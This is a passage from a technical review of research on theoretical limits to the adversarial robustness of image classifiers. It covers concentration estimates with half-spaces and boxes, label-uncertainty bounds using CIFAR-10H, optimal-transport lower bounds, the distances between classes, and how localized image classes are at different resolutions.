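5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other powers and components, and keep the half-space with the smallest expansion.

Raising the entries to a power makes the large ones dominate. For example, a component with entries 0.8 and 0.6 becomes roughly (0.87, 0.49) at a power of 2 and (0.998, 0.056) at a power of 10. ‖w‖₁ falls from 1.4 to 1.36 and then to 1.05. A high enough power puts nearly all the weight on one pixel value.

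Small increases in the power made little difference, so Prescott and colleagues raised it in larger steps to save time. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, they needed about two days to measure how the estimate changes with the number of training images. The box method would have taken at least five times as long. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best half-space for a dataset, because the best direction need not be a power of a principal component.

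### A test with a known answer

To check the algorithm, they used the same Gaussian test as for the box method, in 784 dimensions with an ℓ∞ budget of 1. The formula gives the true smallest expansion, in per cent:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 84.13 | 25.95 |
| Half-space search | 84.18 | 26.37 |
| Box search | 100 | 89.75 |

The half-space for α = 0.05 held 5.20 per cent of the test points, slightly more than the required 5 per cent. The best possible region of that size grows to about 26.6 per cent, so the small excess over 25.95 per cent does not indicate a poor search.

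The powers were essential to this result. Standard Gaussian data vary equally in every direction, so the principal components of a sample are practically random directions. In 784 dimensions, ‖w‖₁ is about 22 for a random direction, so a budget of 1 would move the boundary by about 22 standard deviations, and the expansion would contain every point. The search succeeded because high powers turn a random direction into one that depends almost entirely on a single coordinate.

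The algorithm also needed little data in practice. With about 1,000 training points, the estimate for α = 0.05 was within one percentage point of the true value.

This test favours half-spaces because the theorem guarantees that no other set does better on this distribution. It is good evidence that the search works, but it can't show that half-spaces are a good choice for images.

### Results on image datasets

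For each image dataset, Prescott and colleagues searched for a half-space on a random half of the images and measured it on the other half. They repeated this five times with different splits. The averages on the test images are in per cent:

| Data | ℓ∞ budget | Half-space | Its expansion | Expansion of the box region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 3.64 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.24 | 1.52 | 5.89 |
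| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 7.24 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.27 | 1.98 | 9.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.14 | 5.28 | 8.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 5.22 | 5.68 | 13.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.22 | 6.28 | 18.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.19 | 7.34 | 28.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 5.33 | 6.04 | 11.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 5.34 | 6.82 | 14.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5.24 | 8.01 | 17.46 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5.23 | 5.56 | 10.17 |

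(For Fashion-MNIST at 0.3, the 17.46 in their comparison differs from the 18.87 given earlier for the box method. The half-space result is far below both.)

Some of the box regions were larger before expansion. The SVHN region, for example, held 8.83 per cent of the images. But the half-spaces also grew much less. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the half-space gained about one percentage point and the box region about twelve.

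These figures are upper bounds on h, so a better search could lower them, but not by much. Every set is part of its own expansion, so h cannot be less than α. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with α at 5 per cent, h is therefore between 5 and about 6.3 per cent. On MNIST at 0.3, with α at 1 per cent, it is between 1 and about 1.75 per cent.

This removes most of the uncertainty that the box method left. A classifier that errs on at least 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images can be at most 95 per cent robust even with no attacker. With an attacker, the limit is still at least 93.7 per cent, so concentration lowers it by at most 1.3 percentage points. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets. The figures strongly support this conclusion for limits that follow from h alone.

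Zhang and Evans later obtained similar results using the inside of a few cubes as the error region. They placed the cubes one at a time around CIFAR-10 images. A region of ten cubes grew from 4.8 to 7.6 per cent of the test images at 8/255, and a region of five cubes grew from 5.3 to 12.1 per cent at 16/255. These regions expand more than the half-spaces, but much less than the box regions, which lay outside the boxes. Zhang and Evans also reran the half-space search for classifiers with about 8 per cent risk and found a limit on robustness of about 90 per cent.

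### An illustration with dark images

A simple half-space illustrates how a region in 3,072 dimensions can grow so little. Suppose a classifier errs only on the darkest 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Its error region is a half-space in which every pixel value has the same weight.

An attacker who can change each pixel value by 8/255 can lower an image's mean brightness by at most 8/255, or 0.031, however many pixels it has. Suppose mean brightness follows a normal distribution across images with a standard deviation of 0.12. The darkest 5 per cent are the images at least 1.64 standard deviations below the average. The attacker can move the boundary of this set by 0.031/0.12, or 0.26 standard deviations, so the expansion has probability Φ(−1.64 + 0.26), or about 8 per cent. The attacker cannot darken the other 92 per cent of images enough to bring them into the set.

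A half-space that depends on one pixel value can expand even less. The standard deviation of a weighted sum of pixel values is never more than ‖w‖₁ times that of the most variable pixel value. So in the ℓ∞ norm, no direction has more variation per unit of boundary movement than that single value. If it has a standard deviation of 0.25 and a Gaussian distribution, the boundary moves by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the region grows from 5 to 6.4 per cent. The half-space that Prescott and colleagues found expands slightly less than this. Real pixel values are not Gaussian, so searching other directions is still worthwhile.

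If all 3,072 pixel values were independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 0.25, the theorem would give the same 6.4 per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A low value at this budget therefore mostly reflects how small the budget is compared with the normal variation of a single pixel value, and is not evidence that photographs are less concentrated than random noise.

Photographs and noise do differ in the ℓ2 norm. For the independent values, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 expands any region with 5 per cent of the probability to at least 64 per cent. In the example with dark images, the pixel values tend to rise and fall together. The weighted sum is √3072 times the mean brightness, so its standard deviation is about 6.7. A budget of 0.5 moves the boundary by only 0.075 standard deviations, and the region grows to 5.8 per cent. Mahloujifar and colleagues measured almost the same expansion on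 the real images, where a region made of balls grew to 5.83 per cent at a budget of 0.49. Correlations between pixels can thus be enough to make a distribution far less concentrated in the ℓ2 norm.

Zhang and Evans object to setting a limit using regions such as the darkest images or images with one unusual pixel, because trained classifiers also make errors on other images.

### Three sources of error

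Prescott and colleagues split the difference between h and its estimate into three parts. Let G be the family of sets, μ̂ the sample, and E the set that the algorithm returns. Then

h(μ, α, ε) − μ̂(E(ε)) = modelling error + finite-sample error + optimisation error

with

- modelling error = h(μ, α, ε) − h(μ, α, ε, G)
- finite-sample error = h(μ, α, ε, G) − h(μ̂, α, ε, G)
- optimisation error = h(μ̂, α, ε, G) − μ̂(E(ε))

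The modelling error arises when the family does not contain the best set. It is never positive, because leaving sets out can only raise the smallest expansion. The optimisation error is never positive either, because an algorithm cannot find an expansion smaller than the smallest one in the family. These two errors can therefore only make the estimate too high, while the finite-sample error can make it too high or too low.

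A richer family usually has a smaller modelling error, but it needs more data and is harder to search. For CIFAR-10, a half-space has 3,072 weights and one position, while a region built from 40 boxes has a centre and a width for each box in every dimension, or 245,760 numbers. With that many numbers, the search can miss a good arrangement or fit chance patterns in the training sample, as the box method did on CIFAR-10.

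The boxes, however, have a convergence guarantee that half-spaces lack. With half-spaces, more data removes the finite-sample error, but a modelling error can remain unless the data are Gaussian. On MNIST in the ℓ2 norm, for example, the balls expanded much less than the half-space in the direction of greatest variation, which would be impossible if the digits were Gaussian.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lower limit of 5 per cent means that the modelling and optimisation errors together cannot exceed about 1.3 percentage points. The finite-sample error is also small. Each test set held about 30,000 images, and the estimates varied by only 0.13 points between splits.

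### Other images and larger budgets

The half-space results cover four datasets, all with images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels. Other kinds of images could be more concentrated. Researchers can check by running the same search on them, using the code linked from the UVA Security Research Group's *Improved Estimation of Concentration (ICLR 2021)*.

The objection by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues about higher resolutions has a partial answer for the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose a sharper version of CIFAR-10 replaces each pixel with a block of pixels whose average equals the original value. Let the error region be all the sharp images whose block averages lie in the half-space that Prescott and colleagues found. Changing every value by at most 8/255 changes every block average by at most 8/255, so the region still grows to no more than 6.28 per cent at any resolution. This argument does not cover a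 collection such as ImageNet, whose photographs would form a different dataset from CIFAR-10 even after shrinking.

The narrow range for h also depends on a small budget. Prescott and colleagues went up to 0.4 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.25 (about 64/255) on CIFAR-10, the half-space that depends on one Gaussian pixel value would grow from 5 to 26 per cent. An estimate that high would leave a wide range for h, and it would be unclear whether the data were concentrated or the search had missed a better region. Truth proximity would also be doubtful at budgets that large.

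In the ℓ2 norm, the CIFAR-10 estimates stay low at budgets somewhat above the usual 0.5. Using five balls, Zhang and Evans found a region containing 6.0 per cent of the test images that grew to contain 7.8 per cent at a budget of 1. Another region grew from 5.7 to 8.2 per cent at a budget of 1.5.

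## Limits that take the labels into account

If someone shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10 at random, no classifier could label new photographs better than by guessing. The concentration function h would stay the same, because it depends only on where the images lie. Zhang and Evans argue that a limit that ignores the labels cannot be realistic. The limit still holds for every classifier with the stated risk, but it may be far above the robustness that any learned classifier could reach.

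Zhang and Evans illustrate the problem with two classes that form Gaussian clouds of equal size and spread. A point's true label is that of the nearer centre, so the class boundary lies halfway between the centres. They proved that, for ℓ2 attacks, the error region that expands least is a half-space at the outer edge of one cloud, far from the class boundary.

Suppose the centres are 4 apart and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If a classifier errs on the outermost 2 per cent of points at one end, a budget of 0.5 expands the error region to 5.3 per cent. If the errors instead fill a strip along the class boundary that also contains 2 per cent of points, the region expands to 9.0 per cent. The limit therefore comes from a classifier that labels every point near the boundary correctly and errs only on easy points, whose neighbours all share their label. Copying the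 label of the nearest training point would usually classify these points correctly. A learned classifier is more likely to err near the boundary.

### Label uncertainty

For a more realistic limit, Zhang and Evans consider only error regions whose images people also find relatively hard to label. They used CIFAR-10H, for which Peterson and colleagues had collected labels from many people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Let η(x, y) be the share of annotators who gave image x the label y, and let f\*(x) be the label that CIFAR-10 assigns to it. The label uncertainty of the image is

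1 − η(x, f\*(x)) + max { η(x, y) : y ≠ f\*(x) }

An image's label uncertainty is the share of annotators who rejected the assigned label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. Suppose CIFAR-10 labels a blurry photograph "cat", and 60 per cent of annotators agree, 30 per cent choose "dog" and 10 per cent choose "frog". The photograph's label uncertainty is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the assigned label and 1 if another label is equally popular. It is 2 if everyone chooses the same other label, which suggests that the assigned label is wrong. More than 80 per cent of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2 per cent score above 0.7.

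The label uncertainty of a region is the average score of the images in it. Zhang and Evans look for the region E with the smallest μ(E(ε)) that has both

- a probability μ(E) of at least α, and
- a label uncertainty of at least γ.

One minus this smallest expansion is the highest robustness possible for a classifier whose error region meets both conditions. Setting γ to 0 gives the ordinary limit from h. Raising γ excludes more regions, so the limit falls or stays the same.

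To choose γ, the researchers measured the label uncertainty of real classifiers' errors. They trained networks of several sizes, with and without adversarial training, and checked them at regular intervals. The label uncertainty of the errors rose as the networks became more accurate. They also examined the leading models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The label uncertainty of these models' errors was between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average over all test images was below 0.1. The researchers set γ to 0.17, the low end of that range.

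They then searched for regions made of cubes or balls, as described earlier, but accepted a new cube or ball only if the images it added had an average score of at least 0.17. They used half of the 10,000 images for the search and the other half to measure the result. For classifiers with about 8 per cent risk and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the limit on robust accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 82 per cent. The most robust classifier at the time had a similar risk and a robust accuracy of 66 per cent, so the new limit removes about a third of the gap between that classifier and the old limit.

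### How firm the lower limit is

The reduction is much smaller at other settings. For α at 5 per cent, Zhang and Evans report these limits on robustness, in per cent, measured on the held-out images:

| Norm | Budget | Without the label condition | With label uncertainty of at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 92.4 | 91.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 16/255 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
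| ℓ2 | 1.0 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 | 91.8 | 82.9 |

At a budget of 8/255, the condition lowers the limit by only 1.4 percentage points, and the constrained result varied by about one point between repeated trials. The reduction is larger at larger budgets.

Zhang and Evans present 82 per cent as roughly the most robustness one can hope for, but the search can't establish that. As with the earlier measurements, a better search might find a region that expands less, so the true limit could be higher. The search is also stricter than the definition, since it requires every cube to reach 0.17 by itself, while the definition requires only that the region average 0.17. The search might therefore miss a region that combines a few very ambiguous images with many easy ones, even though that region would satisfy the definition.

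The human labels are another source of error. Zhang and Evans proved that, with enough images and enough cubes or balls, the estimate converges to the true value, except for an uncertainty in γ equal to the average error in the annotators' label shares divided by α. With α at 5 per cent, an average error of 0.01 per image makes γ uncertain by up to 0.2, which is more than the threshold of 0.17 itself. This is a worst case, but the theorem still guarantees little unless the label shares are extremely accurate.

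The threshold comes from existing classifiers, so the limit applies only to models whose errors are about as ambiguous as theirs. A new training method could produce a classifier that errs on different images. The trend during training gives some reason to expect that better classifiers' errors will be even more ambiguous, which would lower the limit. But better classifiers would also have a lower risk, which would raise it.

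A label uncertainty of 0.17 is still quite low. At most 17 per cent of the images in such a region can score 1 or more, so the assigned label is the annotators' most popular choice for at least 83 per cent of them. The leading classifiers therefore make most of their errors on images that people tend to label correctly.

An experiment with abstention suggests how much ambiguous images affect accuracy. Zhang and Evans let an adversarially trained classifier by Carmon and colleagues abstain on the 2 per cent of test images with a label uncertainty above 0.7. Excluding these images raised its accuracy from 89.7 to 90.3 per cent and its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 59.5 to 60.4 per cent. If the attack had succeeded on every excluded image, robust accuracy would have risen to 60.7 per cent.

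The attack therefore succeeded on about 85 per cent of the most ambiguous images, compared with about 40 per cent of all images. But these images are few and account for only about 1.7 of the 40.5 percentage points that the classifier lost to errors and attacks. Zhang and Evans suggest that uncertain inputs may explain the vulnerability of robustly trained models better than concentration does. They may be right, but on these figures the most ambiguous images explain only a small part of that vulnerability.

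A deployed classifier would also need a way to recognise ambiguous images without asking people. Zhang and Evans tried a method that uses a network's predicted probabilities to find mislabelled images. Over 30 per cent of the images it flagged had a human label uncertainty of zero, and fewer than a quarter had an uncertainty above 0.5. Most datasets have no equivalent of CIFAR-10H's human labels, so this mismatch also makes the limit hard to apply to them.

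### Pairs of images that an attacker can merge

Another way to use the labels is to measure how close the classes are. If an image of a cat and an image of a dog are at most 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε can move either one to the point halfway between them. A classifier gives that point a single label, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two images. This argument uses the corrupted-instance definition, in which the right answer is always the original image's label. It needs no assumption about the classifier's risk, so it can give a limit even when a perfectly accurate classifier exists.

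Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact limit for two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Here, matching an image from one class with an image from the other costs 0 if they are at most 2ε apart and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest possible average cost, the smallest share of images on which any classifier can fail under attack is

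(1 − C) / 2

For a finite set of images, finding C means pairing as many close images with different labels as possible, using each image only once. Suppose three cats are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, three dogs are at 3, 6 and 7, and ε is 1, so images are close if they are within 2ε = 2 of each other. Only the dog at 3 is close to any cats, the ones at 1 and 2, and it can be paired with just one of them. The other two pairs are not close, so C, the share of pairs that are not close, is 2/3, and every classifier must fail on at least one image in six.

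A classifier with its boundary at 4 achieves this. It mislabels the dog at 3, but no change of up to 1 moves any other animal across the boundary. A boundary at 2.5 would label all six unperturbed animals correctly, but an attacker could change the labels of both the cat at 2 and the dog at 3. So the most robust classifier is less accurate on unperturbed images than the one with its boundary at 2.5.

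The limit has a simple formula for two Gaussian classes with the same spread. Suppose the labels in the earlier example, with centres 4 apart, instead record which cloud each point came from. The clouds overlap, so even the best classifier misclassifies Φ(−2), or 2.3 per cent, of points. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can shift each cloud 0.5 towards the other, which raises the smallest possible failure rate to Φ(−1.5), or 6.7 per cent.

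Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can shift every coordinate at once, and the results can be very different from those for h. Suppose one coordinate averages 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, while a hundred weaker ones average 0.2 and −0.2, all with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier combines them all and errs on only 1.3 per cent of points. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can erase the difference between the classes in all hundred weak coordinates. Only the strong coordinate then remains useful, and every classifier fails on at least 21 per cent of points. Yet for a risk of 1.3 per cent, h is at most 2.1 per cent, because the errors could fill a half-space that depends on a single weak coordinate.

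Much of this difference comes from the definition of an attack. In this example, a change of 0.2 per coordinate can move about 36 per cent of points into the region where the other class is more likely. Truth proximity therefore fails, and whether the attacker has caused an error or changed the correct answer depends on the choice between the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions.

Bhagoji and colleagues compared 2,000 real training images from each of two classes. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10, the smallest possible failure rate was zero until the ℓ∞ budget exceeded about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. For the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, it was zero at almost every budget below 0.5, the point at which an attacker can turn any image uniform grey. With ℓ2 budgets, the smallest possible failure rate rose above zero within the range tested, but reducing the best classifier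 to guessing took a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, looking at pairs of images is not always enough to find the limit on accuracy. Suppose images of a cat, a dog and a ship are all the same distance apart in the ℓ2 norm. If that distance is 1.9ε, an attacker can move any two of them to the same point, but no single point is within ε of all three. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each midpoint is right half the time. If the distance is 1.7ε, the attacker can move all three to one point, and no classifier can be right more than a third of the time on average.

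In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) handle such cases with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem. It assigns each image a probability of being labelled correctly by the classifier under the worst attack. Whenever an attacker can move several images from different classes to the same point, their probabilities must add up to at most 1. The program finds the highest average probability that these constraints allow.

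The number of groups to check grows very quickly with group size. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 4, the program took about three minutes with pairs alone, almost three hours with groups of three, and more than a day with groups of four. Leaving out the larger groups makes the classifier's task easier, so the limit remains valid but may overstate what a classifier can achieve. In practice, leaving them out made little difference. At a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 had about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, and including them did not change the result. A separate calculation of what some classifier can achieve on the same images nearly matched the limit at small budgets.

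Dai and colleagues report a smallest possible failure rate of zero for CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 2. The best classifiers with a mathematical guarantee of robustness had failure rates of 60 and 80 per cent at those budgets. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class ranged from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, so few images of different classes are close enough to be perturbed into the same image at these budgets. At a budget of 4, most such conflicts were among birds, deer and frogs.

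These limits describe a particular set of images, and they become stricter as the set grows. For the digits 1, 4 and 7, the smallest possible failure rates were as follows, in per cent:

| ℓ2 budget | All training images | 1,000 training images per digit | 1,000 test images per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| 3.5 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 21.8 |

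A larger sample contains more close pairs. The program can also tailor its classifier to the sample, so the failure rate it finds is, on average, no higher than the lowest possible rate for the whole distribution. A high value is therefore evidence of a real limit, but a value of zero might only mean the sample is too small to reveal one.

Later work has made such limits easier to calculate. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, also found that they could ignore interactions among many classes with little harm. They computed limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a linear program and with a faster approximate method called Sinkhorn. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the problem to other ways of scoring a classifier's errors.

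### Distances between classes

If no two images from different classes are within 2ε of each other, an attacker cannot merge any of them, and some classifier is perfectly robust on those images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this holds for four image collections. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from every image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distances were:

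| Data | Budget ε | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet photographs into nine classes. The figures leave out a handful of SVHN and ImageNet images that were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy.)

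Every distance is greater than 2ε. The MNIST distances would also exceed twice the more common budget of 0.3. Yang and colleagues proved that if every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each point to the nearest class is correct under any change smaller than r. After such a change, an image of a cat is still less than r from the cat images and more than r from every other class. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

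Building this classifier requires the location of every possible cat image, and a training set contains only some of them. A new photograph of a cat may be 0.22 from the nearest horse in the training set but 0.3 from the nearest cat, so choosing the label of the nearest training image would be wrong. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that close images from different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. They add that if the samples represent the distribution well, a robust and accurate classifier exists for the whole distribution too.

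Separation greater than 2ε can occur simply because the images are few and far apart, as a control experiment by Yang and colleagues shows. When they assigned random labels to CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and the smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image fell from 0.220 to 0.098. The average distance barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.475 for the test images. They take the fall in the smallest distances as evidence that images of the same class are closer together than images of different classes. But both smallest distances are still well above 2ε, so a perfectly robust classifier exists for the randomly labelled sample too, even though nobody could predict the labels of new images.

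The MNIST distances also overstate how much a digit must change before people read it differently. No two sampled digits from different classes are closer than 0.737, but Tramèr and colleagues changed the label people gave to about a fifth of digits by altering each image by at most 0.3. The altered digits are not in the dataset, and whether they belong to the distribution of natural handwriting is debatable. If they do, the true classes are much closer together than the sampled digits are.

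Yang and colleagues also checked that ordinary networks can represent a robust classifier for the sampled images. Networks they trained with access to the test set reached robust accuracies of 99.98 per cent on MNIST, 99.90 per cent on SVHN and 99.99 per cent on CIFAR-10. Because these networks had already seen the test images, their accuracies do not measure robustness on new images.

Even if a robust classifier exists for the whole distribution, a learner may not be able to find it from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of artificial distributions in which the sign of one coordinate always gives the label. A learner can easily find a linear classifier that is perfectly accurate on new data, and a perfectly robust classifier also exists for every distribution in the family. The paper argues that learning a robust classifier may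 still require far more data than learning an accurate one.

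## How much volume image classes occupy, and what happens as resolution grows

The cube theorem gives no guarantee for a class that fills only a tiny part of the cube. Pal and colleagues proved something close to the converse: if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localized, with almost all its probability in a tiny volume. Later measurements suggest that real image classes are extremely localized, and more so at higher resolutions. Yet networks trained on larger images have been easier to attack.

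### Why a robust class must be localized

Pal and colleagues scale the images to fit inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and assume that no image lies within ε of the ball's surface. Suppose an attacker who can change each image by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε can make a classifier mislabel at most a share δ of images. This share is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a share of at most δ.

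Let A be the region where the classifier gives that class's label. An image of the class is safe only if A contains every point within ε of it. The safe images therefore lie in the core of A, the part left after removing a layer of thickness ε from its edge. The core holds at least 1 − δ of the class.

The rest of the proof limits the core's volume. The n-th root of a volume behaves like a length, and for a cube it is the length of a side. Let r be this length for the ball of radius 1. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result in geometry, expanding any set by ε increases its length by at least εr. The expanded core still fits inside A, so the core's length is at least εr shorter than A's. Since A fits inside the ball, its length is at most r, and the core's length is therefore at most 1 − ε times A's. Raising both to the power n gives

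volume of the core ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ × volume of A ≤ e^(−nε) × volume of A

In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, removing a layer only 0.01 thick leaves at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of A's volume.

Any class of images meets this requirement if A takes up a fair share of the ball. The cube of CIFAR-10 images fits in a ball of radius 27.7. Scaling that ball to radius 1 reduces the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to 0.018, so the core can have at most 5 × 10⁻²⁵ of A's volume. But the whole cube fills only about 10⁻⁹⁶⁶ of the ball, so even a class spread evenly over the cube is small enough.

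The argument behind the cube theorem implies that if a classifier assigns at most half the cube to a class, the images in that class that are safe at a budget of 0.5 occupy at most 10.5 per cent of the cube. A class must therefore be somewhat localized to be robust at this budget, but not extremely so.

The theorem also implies little about some unbalanced problems. In an example from Pal and colleagues, 95 per cent of the images are dogs and the classifier always answers "dog". It is right 95 per cent of the time under any attack, although the dog images may be barely localized. With K equally common classes and a failure rate of δ, every class must be localized, but up to Kδ of each class may lie outside its small volume. For ten classes and a failure rate of 5 per cent, the theorem guarantees only that half of each class lies in a small volume.

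Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, extended the result to attackers who may change only k of the n values, but by any amount. They also introduced the name "localized", which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later adopted. If a robust classifier gives a class a share v of the cube, almost all of that class must lie in a volume of at most

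e^(−k²/n) / (1 − v)

If a class covers a tenth of the cube, the images in it that resist changes to 136 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values can occupy at most 0.27 per cent of the cube. For changes to 10 values, the formula gives a limit larger than the whole cube, so it doesn't restrict the volume.

### Why the classes must also be far apart

Localized classes can overlap, so Pal and colleagues also require them to be separated. They prove that if each class has a set that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier fails on at most δ + γ of images under attack.

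Their classifier labels a point "cat" if it is within ε of the cat set and not within ε of any other class's set. A cat image more than 2ε from every other set therefore keeps its label after any change of at most ε, as it does under the nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues.

This proof shows that the separation is enough to make the classifier robust, without using the volume of the sets. Any localization that robustness requires then follows from the first theorem.

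A separation of only ε between classes is not enough in general, though Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might need no more than that. Suppose all cats are in one tiny cluster and all dogs in another, 1.5ε away. Neither class lies within ε of the other, but an attacker can move images from both to the halfway point, where any classifier must give them the same label and so gets one entire class wrong.

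They think that natural images probably meet the condition, because a small change to a photograph of a dog does not make it look like a cat. The distances between classes in existing datasets are consistent with this, though these distances are measured on finite samples. Pal and colleagues add that the sets of cat and dog images may have very complicated shapes. A network could approximate these sets well enough to label ordinary images correctly and still make errors close to most of those images.

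Their example on the sphere, in which one class is clustered tightly around a point P, shows how much the arrangement of a class matters. A budget of 0.1 can move every member of that class across the boundary, but in 100 dimensions it can move few members of the other class across, because almost all of them are near the equator, far from P.

Pal and colleagues also consider classes that gather around opposite poles. Suppose each class occupies half the sphere, and its points are equally likely to lie at any distance from its pole, up to the equator. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can then move only 6.4 per cent of each class across the equator. If each class were instead spread evenly over its half of the sphere in 100 dimensions, the attacker could move about 68 per cent. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the data are distributed.

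### Measuring the volume of image classes

To find out how localized real images are, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues built three datasets with the same pictures at several resolutions:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images from ten image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each one.

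They shrank large images, so the smaller versions show the same content with less detail. Shafahi and colleagues had instead enlarged small images of digits by copying pixels, which adds no detail.

The researchers estimated the volume of each class by drawing a box around its images. The sides of the box follow the principal components of the class, so that the box is narrow wherever the images vary little. The length of each side is the difference between the largest and smallest values along that component, and multiplying all the lengths gives the volume. They then calculated the rate

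λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

A box with volume e^(−λn) has sides with a geometric mean of e^(−λ), so a higher λ means a smaller box. The results were as follows:

| Images | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, whole dataset | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
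| Food-30, whole dataset | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, whole dataset | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For the average class of seeds, the mean side falls from 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.054 at 96 × 96. The volume falls much faster, from about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ to about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁰⁰, because the number of dimensions also rises, from 3,072 to 27,648.

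### What these volumes mean for the cube theorem

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put the estimates into the cube theorem. The theorem's guarantee is strongest when a class is spread evenly over its box, which gives a peak density U of e^(λn). Any unevenness raises U and weakens the guarantee.

They measure the attack by γ, the mean squared change per pixel value, which equals ε²/n. In the favourable case, the theorem guarantees that the vulnerable share of the class is at least

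1 − e^(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ))

If πγ is clearly less than λ, the exponential is very large and the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore informative only when γ is above roughly λ/π. For the average class of seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, this threshold is 0.80/π, or about 0.25.

A mean squared change of 0.25 is enough to destroy any image, because turning an image uniformly grey changes each value by at most 0.5. At 96 × 96 pixels, the threshold is 0.93, which is close to the change from solid black to solid white. The attacks in the study typically needed a mean squared change of only 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, or an average change per value of about 2.5 to 0.25 steps out of 255.

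The estimates would have to be too high by a factor of roughly 900 or more to alter this conclusion. λ would have to be below about 0.0007 for the theorem to guarantee anything at a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴ in 3,072 dimensions. The lowest estimate for any class was 0.66, for photographs of pizza at 32 × 32 pixels.

### How accurate the volumes are

The exact values of λ are much less certain than the failure of the cube theorem, partly because they depend on the units. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every side of the box would be 255 times as long and λ would fall by 5.5, making every entry in the table negative. A value of λ is therefore meaningful only relative to some other volume, such as that of the cube.

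The difference in λ between a class and its whole dataset does not depend on the units. As resolution increases, it rises from 0.37 to 0.60 for the seeds, from 0.17 to 0.41 for the food, and from 0.11 to 0.24 for the generated images. Individual classes thus become more localized relative to their datasets, but most of the increase in λ is shared by the whole dataset.

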